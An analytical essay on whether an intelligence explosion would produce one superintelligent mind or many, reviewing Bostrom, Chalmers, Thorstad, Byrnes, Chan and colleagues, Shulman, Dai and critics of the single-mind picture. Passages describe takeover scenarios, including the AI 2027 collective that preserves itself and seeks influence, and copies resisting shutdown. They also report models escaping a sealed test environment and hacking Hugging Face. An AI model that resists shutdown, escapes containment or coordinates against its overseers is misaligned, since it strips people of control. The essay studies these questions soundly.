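|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion | 9 months | just under 3 years |
| stays the same | 18 months | about 15 years |
| rises in proportion | 3 years | about 1,500 years |

If recalcitrance falls in proportion, the formula gives infinite capability after exactly three years, but by then it no longer describes anything real.

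Bostrom's illustration assumed that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, would fall. According to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the system doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. These figures assume that outside developers alone would double the system every 18 months, and that the system starts by contributing as much effort as they do.

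The historical support for falling recalcitrance was Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. If constant effort keeps doubling a system's power, each unit of improvement must be getting easier. Thorstad objects that the effort grew. Chip makers needed about 18 times as much research effort to keep the trend going in 2014 as in 1971, so he concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

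Thorstad's correction matters less than it seems to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If effort rose 18-fold while the gain per year rose three-million-fold, the effort behind each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 160,000. Each *doubling* did become harder, as Thorstad says, but Bostrom's ratio uses the effort per unit of improvement, which fell nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed. If research effort had grown in step with the chips, Moore's law would have sped up enormously. Yudkowsky makes this point when he asks what happens to the law once computers do the research.

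Thorstad's better objection is that growth in computing hardware is not the same as growth in intelligence. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, they found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

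But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad asks defenders of an intelligence explosion to say which scale they mean, and why a large number on it would bring great power. The request is fair, and I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't meet it, because it sets a threshold, beating everyone at everything, without giving a scale.

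### Chalmers's premises and Thorstad's doubts

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, laid out the reasoning in steps so that a critic would have to say which one fails:

1. There will be AI of at least human level before long.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long.

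Chalmers qualified every line of his argument with "absent defeaters", meaning barring things like wars, shortages or a decision not to build the next system. He defined superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon" within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect a slow takeoff.

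Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that scientists will be able to emulate a brain on a computer, and that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did so without foresight. He supported the second by observing that developers can usually improve a method soon after it first works. The third depends on his "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

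If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the series. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than that starting system. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

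A teacher in one of his audiences showed how much the argument depends on the thesis. Suppose we train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher. Teachers can train other teachers, so the superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. In his reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers suggested that the human brain limits how much better each generation of teachers can get. Programs don't have that limit, but they may have others.

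Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that does not treat intelligence as one thing. It requires some ability, such as skill at programming AI systems, that lets a system build others with more of that ability. Gains in that ability must also lead to gains in others, such as skill at science or persuasion. The link can be loose, because a system that is excellent at programming but poor at chemistry might still build one that is excellent at chemistry. Evans and colleagues' claim that intelligence has many dimensions affects this version only if the dimensions are so independent that progress in programming AI improves no other ability.

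Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level, but he attacks the growth assumptions. Chalmers supported proportionality by arguing that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example shows the value of design ability, which may not be the same as intelligence.

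His general reasons for doubt come from other growth processes. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Bottlenecks can also limit progress. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Growth that looks explosive often levels off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and calculated that it would become infinite in 2026, but the population is now a little over eight billion.

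In the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published article he uses the milder word "undersupported", which fits his evidence better. He also writes there that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, a much stronger claim than his arguments support.

The best reply is that growth will level off, but could go far enough first to matter. Thorstad argues against a sustained explosion that carries AI several orders of magnitude past us, and he allows that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. In his bottleneck example, research can speed up at most tenfold, but at that rate it would still do a decade's work in a year. Chalmers needs proportionality to hold for only a limited number of generations, and he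 points out that running more systems at higher speeds could produce much of the gain even if designs stopped improving. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

The historical cases also need to be applied to AI with care, because the research effort in them grew slowly and the research itself did not drive that growth. Drug discoveries did not produce more drug researchers, whereas AI research can produce additional AI researchers. Ideas could therefore become much harder to find while the supply of research effort grew even faster. Whether that would happen has to be measured, and neither Chalmers nor Thorstad tried to measure it. Thorstad has shown that Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments alone do not justify confidence in an explosion. But a takeoff could be fast and large and then stop, without the kind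 of growth he finds so hard to believe.

### Byrnes and the missing algorithm

Bostrom had also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, without a long chain of improvements. Thorstad replied that this restates the hope without giving evidence for it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, offers some evidence in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects a new kind of AI to go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly, after a small group of researchers finds a learning method closer to the brain's.

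Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly the same six layers, and he regards it as a single general learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because its blueprint fits into a small genome and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design, unmodified, invented farming, computers and rockets. So there is at least one very powerful learning method that AI researchers have not found, and Byrnes thinks they could find it suddenly.

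Byrnes guesses that this method could train a human-level system from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power developers were using to train language models in 2022. An enormous number of such chips already exist, so whoever found the method could scale it up at once. He estimates that getting from the first rough version to superintelligence would take about 30 person-years of work. If the work divided neatly, 300 AI researchers running at ten times human speed would finish it in under four days. He thinks a better algorithm on existing hardware would be enough for a fast takeoff, without recursive self-improvement.

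Byrnes thinks today's language models are a misleading guide to future AI because most of their power comes from imitating human text. He expects imitation to bring them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but not much further. In Shapira's interview with him, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he predicts that they will level off before they become truly dangerous. Developers make up for what the models lack with huge amounts of computing power and special engineering for each new skill. To get a model to run a restaurant, they might collect thousands of emails from restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, whereas a person can open a restaurant and learn by running it. Extrapolating from language models therefore suggests that AI will need giant data centres, large companies and years of visible progress, but Byrnes thinks the next method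 will need none of these.

Some parts of this argument have held up better than others. Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, to illustrate that a problem can go unsolved for a long time and still have a short solution. Nobody had proved it when he wrote in 2025. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's language model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are limited to existing human knowledge, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answer and developers can train a model on the results, though it is weaker evidence about tasks like running a restaurant.

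The estimate of one graphics card is also very uncertain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or connections between neurons, and storing a single byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. This is a serious problem for the estimate if synapses correspond to the adjustable numbers in an artificial network, but nobody knows whether they do.

The cortex is good evidence that a better learning method exists, but poor evidence about who will find it or when. Neuroscientists have looked for it for decades without success. Byrnes gives examples of simple ideas that arrived surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases, but suitcase makers were not spending billions of dollars a year on the search. If large laboratories set thousands of language-model agents to look for new methods, one of those laboratories seems at least as likely as a small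 group to find it first. Byrnes doubts that language models will make the discovery, but says he would worry just as much about what followed if they did.

### One mind or only a loop

The argument for speed depends very little on the number of minds. Yudkowsky asked whether *k* could rise above 1 for a single AI "or a global population of AIs", and he explained in a footnote that he wrote "agency" to include well-coordinated groups. Bostrom's ratio has a term for effort but none for the number of minds supplying it. Each generation in Chalmers's series could be a thousand cooperating programs. Byrnes's argument requires a single algorithm, but he compares it to the design of the human brain, which already has eight billion copies.

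The chimpanzee comparison depends more on the individual, because Yudkowsky uses it to estimate how much can be gained from changes to a single brain. If most of the human advantage came from groups, the comparison would support large gains from better communication among AIs but provide little evidence about an AI working alone.

The claim that growth would stay inside one system needs separate support. The system's improvements would have to be secret or useless to its rivals, and it would have to spread over more and more hardware without splitting into parts with goals of their own. Yudkowsky thought that if the returns on self-improvement were high enough, growth would stay inside one system even without these conditions. If a simple trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would find the same trick in that time. He called that example too extreme to be plausible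 even to him, and if the gap were five months, it would be far less obvious that no rival would find the trick.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presented the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. This avoids the objection that intelligence is not one thing, because a system can do both extremely well whether it has one faculty or hundreds. The definition suits their argument, since a system that steers the world better than people do is dangerous whatever psychologists conclude about general intelligence. But it does not establish that a system skilled at steering a conversation would also be able to steer an economy.

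In 2013, Yudkowsky answered the objection that there will be many AIs by asking how they would treat humans. He argued that AIs might be able to inspect each other's source code and so make agreements that each could trust. They could not inspect a human brain in the same way, so the natural outcome would be for them to bargain with each other and leave people out. He did see one advantage in having many AIs. A single AI that did not care about humans would leave them nothing, but if a million AIs shared the universe and only one cared, people might still get a millionth of everything, which he thought was "quite a lot of matter and energy".

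## An explosion carried by millions of copies

Training a large AI model takes months and vast computing power, but once a company has trained one, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. If the model were as good at AI research as the company's best staff, the company would gain an enormous number of excellent researchers almost overnight. Someone who expects this can agree with Evans and colleagues that there will be many minds and still expect a fast takeoff.

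*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out this position. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate their own research. Chan and colleagues focus on an explosion driven by better software alone, which would not have to wait for new chip factories. They cite Good, Turing, and Evans and colleagues for the idea that AI systems will design better successors, although Evans and colleagues wrote their essay to reject the usual version of that idea.

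### A research staff of millions

As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers, the computing power one leading developer has today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

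The figure assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's, though they might have to think for far longer. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, most of which presumably serves customers. But even if the lowest figure is right and the company gives research only a tenth of that capacity, it would still have 200,000 AI researchers.

It is harder to say how much faster the copies would make progress. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That is true, but it doesn't follow that having ten times as many researchers, or researchers ten times faster, would speed up progress as much. A restaurant with ten cooks would be in serious trouble if it lost nine of them, but it would not serve ten times as many meals if it hired ninety more to share the same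 stove.

The second part of the mechanism is growth in the workforce. Chan and colleagues write that at the current pace of efficiency improvements, a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years, whereas the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. The range is wide because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A 100-fold gain takes about two years at the slower rate and about eight months at the faster one. Better hardware accounts for some of the fall in price, so software improvements alone would take longer to produce a 100-fold gain.

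Better software can allow more copies to run on the same chips, or make each copy more capable. Chan and colleagues' model of the loop treats both as additions to one stock of research labour. They call this assumption questionable, since even very many mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Bostrom had a similar suspicion about collective superintelligence. If this suspicion is correct, an explosion would need more capable copies as well as more of them, but it still would not require a single mind.

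Four frictions could slow the loop:

- New ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work.
- Experiments need computing power, and training needs data.
- Some research tasks may be hard to automate.
- Some processes simply take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more.

The evidence on all four is mixed or indirect, although the available estimates of returns to research effort point towards acceleration. Extra copies help with some frictions more than others. Running a million copies would not by itself shorten a three-month training run, and the copies would all have to share the same chips.

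This account does not require a single titanic mind. At the start, each copy could be about as able as a good human researcher, and the copies could debate, specialise and review one another's work, as Evans and colleagues recommend. If Evans and colleagues are right that well-organised groups reason better than individuals, good organisation would make the workforce more productive and the takeoff faster.

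### Would the copies act as one?

A workforce of copies might still behave like a single agent. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on an online forum, argues that a developer who trained just one generally intelligent system would have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. It might then be useful to think of the whole group as one AI. The essay suggests that the problem for chimpanzees was millions of humans who learned from each other, rather than one clever human.

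Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gave a more specific reason to expect unity. The paper is about emulations, software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. It defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, as worker bees do for a hive. In January 2010, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general in an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

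Suppose an emulated engineer does her best work in the first hour after a good night's sleep. Her employer could save her state as she wakes, then start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It works well only with copies that accept deletion. If competition had pushed wages down to the cost of running the software, even a modest advantage would let willing copies outbid unwilling ones for hardware, until superorganisms, groups of these willing copies, made up most of the population.

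The same procedure keeps the copies' values alike. An employer or government could test the saved version exhaustively, then replace each copy with a fresh one before experience changed it. Billions of such copies could staff an army, a police force and a civil service without ideological drift. Two rival states could send joint inspection teams of copies from both sides, and reset the teams regularly so that no inspector took secrets home. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form. The singleton might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

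Today's language models are closer to this arrangement than human brains are. Every conversation with a model starts from the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, and often carries nothing over to the next. Developers did not need generations of competition to produce workers they could reset.

The computer engineer Wei Dai reached a similar conclusion through the economics of firms. In a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* (2008), he compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that do. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting managers and staff to serve the owners. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than companies, since two AIs could create a third to act for both.

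Dai later described merging as combining the AIs' utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. That would undermine the economist Robin Hanson's hope that powerful machines would keep the peace among themselves by law, and that the same law would protect human property.

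Copies of one AI would not have to merge. Human companies stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of staff. Ten employees form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argued that a company staffed by AIs loyal to its chief executive would avoid almost all the costs that come from people wanting different things, such as office politics and constant monitoring, and could therefore grow much larger. He saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy, and thought some countries might nationalise everything to achieve this.

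Two hundred thousand copies loyal to the same aim would avoid conflict, but they would still have to find out who is doing what, which takes messages and time. Dai also assumes that the model is loyal to the chief executive, which developers cannot yet guarantee. However, agents may coordinate without anyone asking them to, as they did in the 2026 incident that Törnberg describes.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with three co-authors in 2025, describes such a workforce. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses 6% of its computing power to run about 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The story treats the copies of Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, as one character. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this in a note, arguing that the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation and have fewer factions. In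 the story, a single copy does not mind being shut down, because that happens constantly in ordinary research and resisting would hold up the work. But the collective does try to preserve itself and gain influence, for much the same reasons as a human corporation.

The scenario is not evidence that real copies would behave this way, and some of its other details make unity look less secure. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that medium-sized subdivisions of the collective also try to preserve themselves. In human companies, the same tendency leads departments to fight over budgets. They also write that in two months Agent-4's copies live through about a decade of their own history, in which new ideas spread and mutate. Many political parties have split in less than a decade, so the copies would have time to divide too.

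### Why copies might drift apart

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that evolution and human organisations both align values within a brain or a team but do much worse across a species or a nation. One reason for the difficulty at larger scales is that members do different tasks. If one copy spends a year on tax law and another on chip design, there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned, and a copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade would deliver most of Shulman's gains more easily than shared values. He granted that workers trained for one kind of job might all be copies of the same original, which would help them coordinate a bit better, but he saw no reason to expect this across a whole civilisation.

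His point about learning is the hardest to answer. A copy that keeps its memories for six months gets better at its work, but may also come to believe or want different things. Resetting it every hour would keep it loyal, but it would always be new to the job. Developers might get around this by training the next version of the shared model on what all the copies have learned. Every copy would then have that knowledge and the same starting point, though the knowledge would spread only as fast as developers could retrain the model.

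A 2023 essay in the magazine Palladium goes much further than Hanson and concludes that no agent could stay unified enough to rule the world. It argues that parts of a system with different functions develop different interests even if they agree on ultimate values, as military branches and intelligence agencies do. This is probably true of any large organisation of agents, but it doesn't make a singleton impossible. The branches of the American military have competed for funding for generations and still fight wars together. The essay also appeals to theorems, such as Gödel's, about the limits of formal systems that reason about themselves, but people routinely cooperate without proving anything about one another.

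Copies with different owners or instructions can also work against each other. Two law firms on opposite sides of a case could use copies of the same model, and each copy would look for weaknesses in the other's argument. If one had read only the plaintiff's files and the other only the defendant's, they might also disagree about what happened. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that simultaneous copies with the same persona can hold contradictory beliefs. *The Pando Problem* points out that one set of weights could also support different personas, such as the polite assistant Claude and a sneaky character the essay calls Fraud.

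### Counting the minds in one company

Suppose a company runs 200,000 copies of one model. It uses 150,000 of them for its own research, in three divisions that share a pool of chips. It rents the other 50,000 to 500 client firms, a hundred copies each. The number of minds depends on how one counts:

| Count by | Number of minds | What the count helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | How far a single flaw would spread |
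| Running instances | 200,000 | How much work gets done |
| Goals | 1, 501, 503 or more | Which copies would help each other in a conflict |
| Legal control | 501 | Who would have to answer for the damage |

Counting by weights is simple because there is one file. Running instances are easy to count at any given moment, but if each lasts an hour before a new one replaces it, the company runs 4.8 million in a day. A worker may also not correspond to a single instance. In *AI 2027*, each automated coder has the equivalent of about eight copies of Agent-3 working inside it.

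Goals are the most difficult to count by. If every copy does as its employer asks, there are 501 groups, one for the company's research and one for each of the 500 clients. If the three research divisions start to put their own share of the chips ahead of the company's interests, there are 503. But all 200,000 copies might have picked up the same unintended aim in training, such as keeping their model in use when the company wants to replace it. They would then be one agent on the most important matter, however differently they behaved at work.

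Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that when the law tries to influence AIs directly, it should count them by their goals. In their example, nobody can tell the identical twins Anna and Betty apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either gets her way, the law has to punish both and treat them as one. The same reasoning applies to switching an AI off. A copy has little reason to resist when a user closes a conversation if thousands of other copies will keep pursuing its goals, but a copy with goals of its own might resist.

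To keep humans responsible, Arbel and colleagues want the law to trace each action to a person or organisation behind it. In the example, that would be the company or one of its 500 clients, although the company could switch off every copy. They would also create "algorithmic corporations", which AIs would run and humans would own. The AIs running a corporation would not want to lose its money and computing power, so they would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. The corporation's legal boundary would gradually come to match the boundary of a group of AIs with shared goals. This works only if the AIs in charge can tell which others share their goals, which human developers cannot yet do reliably.

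Evans and colleagues are clearly right that such a company would contain many minds if each running instance is a mind. But we can infer very little from the number of instances about whether they would act together against everyone else. That depends on their goals, which nobody can determine by inspecting the weights.

### What Chan and colleagues want governments to do

Chan and colleagues' advice is about companies, data centres and the speed of research, so it applies whether superintelligence is one mind or many. They name three priorities.

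The first is to find out how far companies have automated their research. Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them, so much of the evidence is private. Governments could require standard reports on the share of research that AI systems do, the pace of progress, and how each company divides its spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They could also place independent auditors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants.

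The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could allow further development only with adequate safety measures, limit how fast capabilities rise, and prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They could also fund safety research and negotiate verifiable agreements with rival states. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

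The third is to prepare society to adapt. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for sudden job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI systems, as well as better medical defences against biological attacks that AI makes easier. They also want safeguards on governments' use of AI, and AI systems that citizens and civil society groups can use to detect and contest abuses. Some of these protections take years to set up, so a government that waited for clear signs of an explosion would probably act too late.

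## Is the single-mind picture a category error?

Chan and colleagues treat an intelligence explosion as something that might or might not happen. Some critics go further and say that a machine "smarter than humans", or one mind far above all others, is a confused idea, like the weight of Tuesday. If they are right, nobody needs evidence about chips or research budgets to reject the single-mind picture.

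Critics argue in three ways that the single-mind picture is a category error, which philosophers also call a category mistake. They say that intelligence is not a quantity, that it belongs to groups and not to individuals, or that "one mind" has no clear meaning for software.

### Ryle's visitor to Oxford

The term "category error" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Descartes' myth* (1949), the first chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle imagined a foreigner who tours the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices of Oxford and then asks where the university is. The university is the way these parts work together, but the visitor thinks it is another institution alongside them. Ryle thought Descartes had made a similar mistake by treating the mind as a second thing inside the body, a "Ghost in the Machine".

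A category error makes a claim senseless, while an empirical error makes it false. If the visitor had said that Oxford has a college named after Napoleon, a list of the colleges would prove him wrong. But no list would help him find a university standing next to the colleges, because he has not described anything that anyone could find. So if we can describe what would have to happen for a claim to be true, the claim is at worst false.

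Another test for a category mistake is whether its negation also sounds odd. "The number two isn't blue" is about as odd as "The number two is blue", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*. The negation of an ordinary falsehood, such as the one about Napoleon, is true and doesn't sound odd.

Neither test is perfect. Ryle himself called Descartes's doctrine "entirely false", and philosophers still disagree about whether category mistakes are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that they are meaningless as the most popular, but sets out serious problems for it. For example, "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" makes sense as a report of a dream, which is hard to explain if the last five words mean nothing. W. V. Quine dismissed the view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". On any account,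 though, nobody has to examine the number two to find out whether it is blue. If the charge of category error succeeded, the critics would likewise not need to produce evidence.

### Who makes the charge

Evans and colleagues do not use the phrase "category error". They call the single-mind picture "almost certainly wrong", which leaves a small chance that it is right, whereas a senseless claim can be neither right nor wrong. They also forecast that intelligence will grow like a city instead, so they seem to think the two pictures compete to describe the same future. They come closest to Ryle's idea of a category error when they write that it is "unclear what we even mean" by human scale.

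*AI as Social Technology* does use the phrase "category error". Farrell and Shalizi apply it to people who see today's large models as early versions of agents with their own motives. They object to treating a model as an agent at all, so their objection would apply to a million agents as much as to one. It also fails the test for a category error, because we can easily say what a self-motivated agent would do. It would pursue aims nobody had given it, and keep pursuing them when people tried to stop it. Whether AI systems will behave like that is a question of fact.

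The New Atlantis prefers an old Marxist term, "false reification", for the belief that intelligence is a unified thing.

People who believe in general intelligence have also accused their critics of a category error. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that the concept "makes absolutely no sense". Hassabis answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* described this reply as accusing LeCun of a fundamental category error. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, Hassabis objects that people who argue this way confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal mind could learn anything, while a general one can learn a very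 wide range of things. Confusing the two is a mistake, but not a category mistake in Ryle's sense.

LeCun rejects general intelligence as nonsense, but a commenter on the forum page *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". That is very close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, so rejecting the term may make little difference to the forecast.

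### Is intelligence a quantity?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, makes the boldest charge. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He objects to graphs like Bostrom's, which plot intelligence on one axis as if it were loudness. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, similarly denied that people and machines are climbing a single ladder.

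Kelly does not stick to his claim that the concept is meaningless. He predicts that no one entity will do everything we do better than we do, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. A sufficiently good machine would refute that forecast. He also asks why humans could not already be at the maximum of intelligence, but this question makes little sense if nobody can compare minds.

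His reason for the forecast is that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each task. This may well be true, but the single-mind picture is about beating humans, who are not the best possible specialists. A Swiss army knife cuts worse than a chef's knife but much better than a sharp stone. A general system could also call on specialist programs.

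Scott Alexander answers this kind of objection in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, by arguing that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" means that Tyson would win at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and so on, which doesn't require a mysterious essence of strength. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might punch harder and the other lift more. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but it may make no sense to ask whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

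Some invented scores out of 100 make the difference between these cases exact:

| Ability | Human expert | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 75 | 95 |
| Programming | 55 | 70 | 90 |
| Persuasion | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Visual perception | 90 | 92 | 60 |

System A beats the human in every row, so its total is higher whatever weights we give the four abilities. A would still win if we rescored each row on a different scale, as long as better performance always earned a higher score. So we can judge A better than the human without a single scale of intelligence.

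System B scores higher than the human on three of the four abilities and lower on visual perception. If the four count equally, B averages 78.75 and the human 67.5. But if visual perception counts for more than about 45% of the total, and the other three share the rest equally, the human comes out ahead. We have no way to know which weights are correct, so there may be no fact about which of them is more intelligent. Kelly is therefore right about systems like B, though not about systems like A.

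B could still be more dangerous, because it is better at mathematics and programming, which AI research depends on. Riemer and Peter mention a real case, which OpenAI disclosed days before Altman declared that we were in the singularity. During a security test, two of OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The seriousness of the break-in didn't depend on whether anyone could place those models on a ladder.

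Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the objection more carefully. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. Since there are countless possible goals and environments, any formula that combines performance across them into one number is arbitrary, and another equally plausible formula might give the same system a very different score. They still accept some comparisons, such as that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure.

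They expect AI to look like System B. They think humans will probably keep some strengths, however good machines become at academic work, because AI systems work so differently from brains. They call this "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman ability and errors few humans would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They also warn against reading too much into such errors, since people also fall for optical illusions. This is a reasonable forecast about what AI will be able to do, but it could be wrong.

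### Scales and explosions

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has tried to supply the missing weights. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses a definition that he developed with Shane Legg, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is how well the agent can expect to do in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20. The result is a score between 0 and 1.

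This gives "smarter than humans" a definite meaning, so the phrase cannot be senseless. But the definition may not remove the arbitrariness. The shortest description depends partly on the programming language, and no general method can calculate it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly say that Hutter has chosen one set of weights among many.

Doubts about scales damage claims about speed more than claims about rank. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score, *I*, rises steadily towards 1, which stands for perfect play. On this scale, nothing dramatic happens as *I* goes from 0.9 to 1. But if we measure the same program by 1/(1 − *I*), it scores 10 when *I* is 0.9, 100 when *I* is 0.99, and infinity when it plays perfectly. The games are identical, but only the second scale shows an explosion. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, though he adds that among nearly perfect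 agents a tiny advantage might decide who survives.

Both scales rank better programs above worse ones and differ only in the shape of the curve, so the best answer to Thorstad's request for a scale is to use units that are meaningful on their own. For example, we can check the claim "The system will do ten years of a research team's work in a month" without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

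However, the self-improvement loop behind an intelligence explosion does not require an exact scale of intelligence. Alexander gives the example of steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger, even if there is no exact quantity called strength. He claims only that an intelligence explosion is coherent in the same way, and says this does not show that one will happen.

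### Does intelligence belong to groups?

Some words apply only to groups. Rabbits can be numerous, for example, but a single rabbit can't. If "intelligent" worked the same way, no single mind could be superintelligent. Evans and colleagues seem to suggest something like this when they write that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one".

But "Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler" makes sense, and it compares two individuals. Evans and colleagues also describe the society they expect as made up of "socially intelligent minds", so its members must be intelligent too. Their remaining point, that each person's intelligence depends heavily on other people, is a claim about causes, and evidence can count for or against it.

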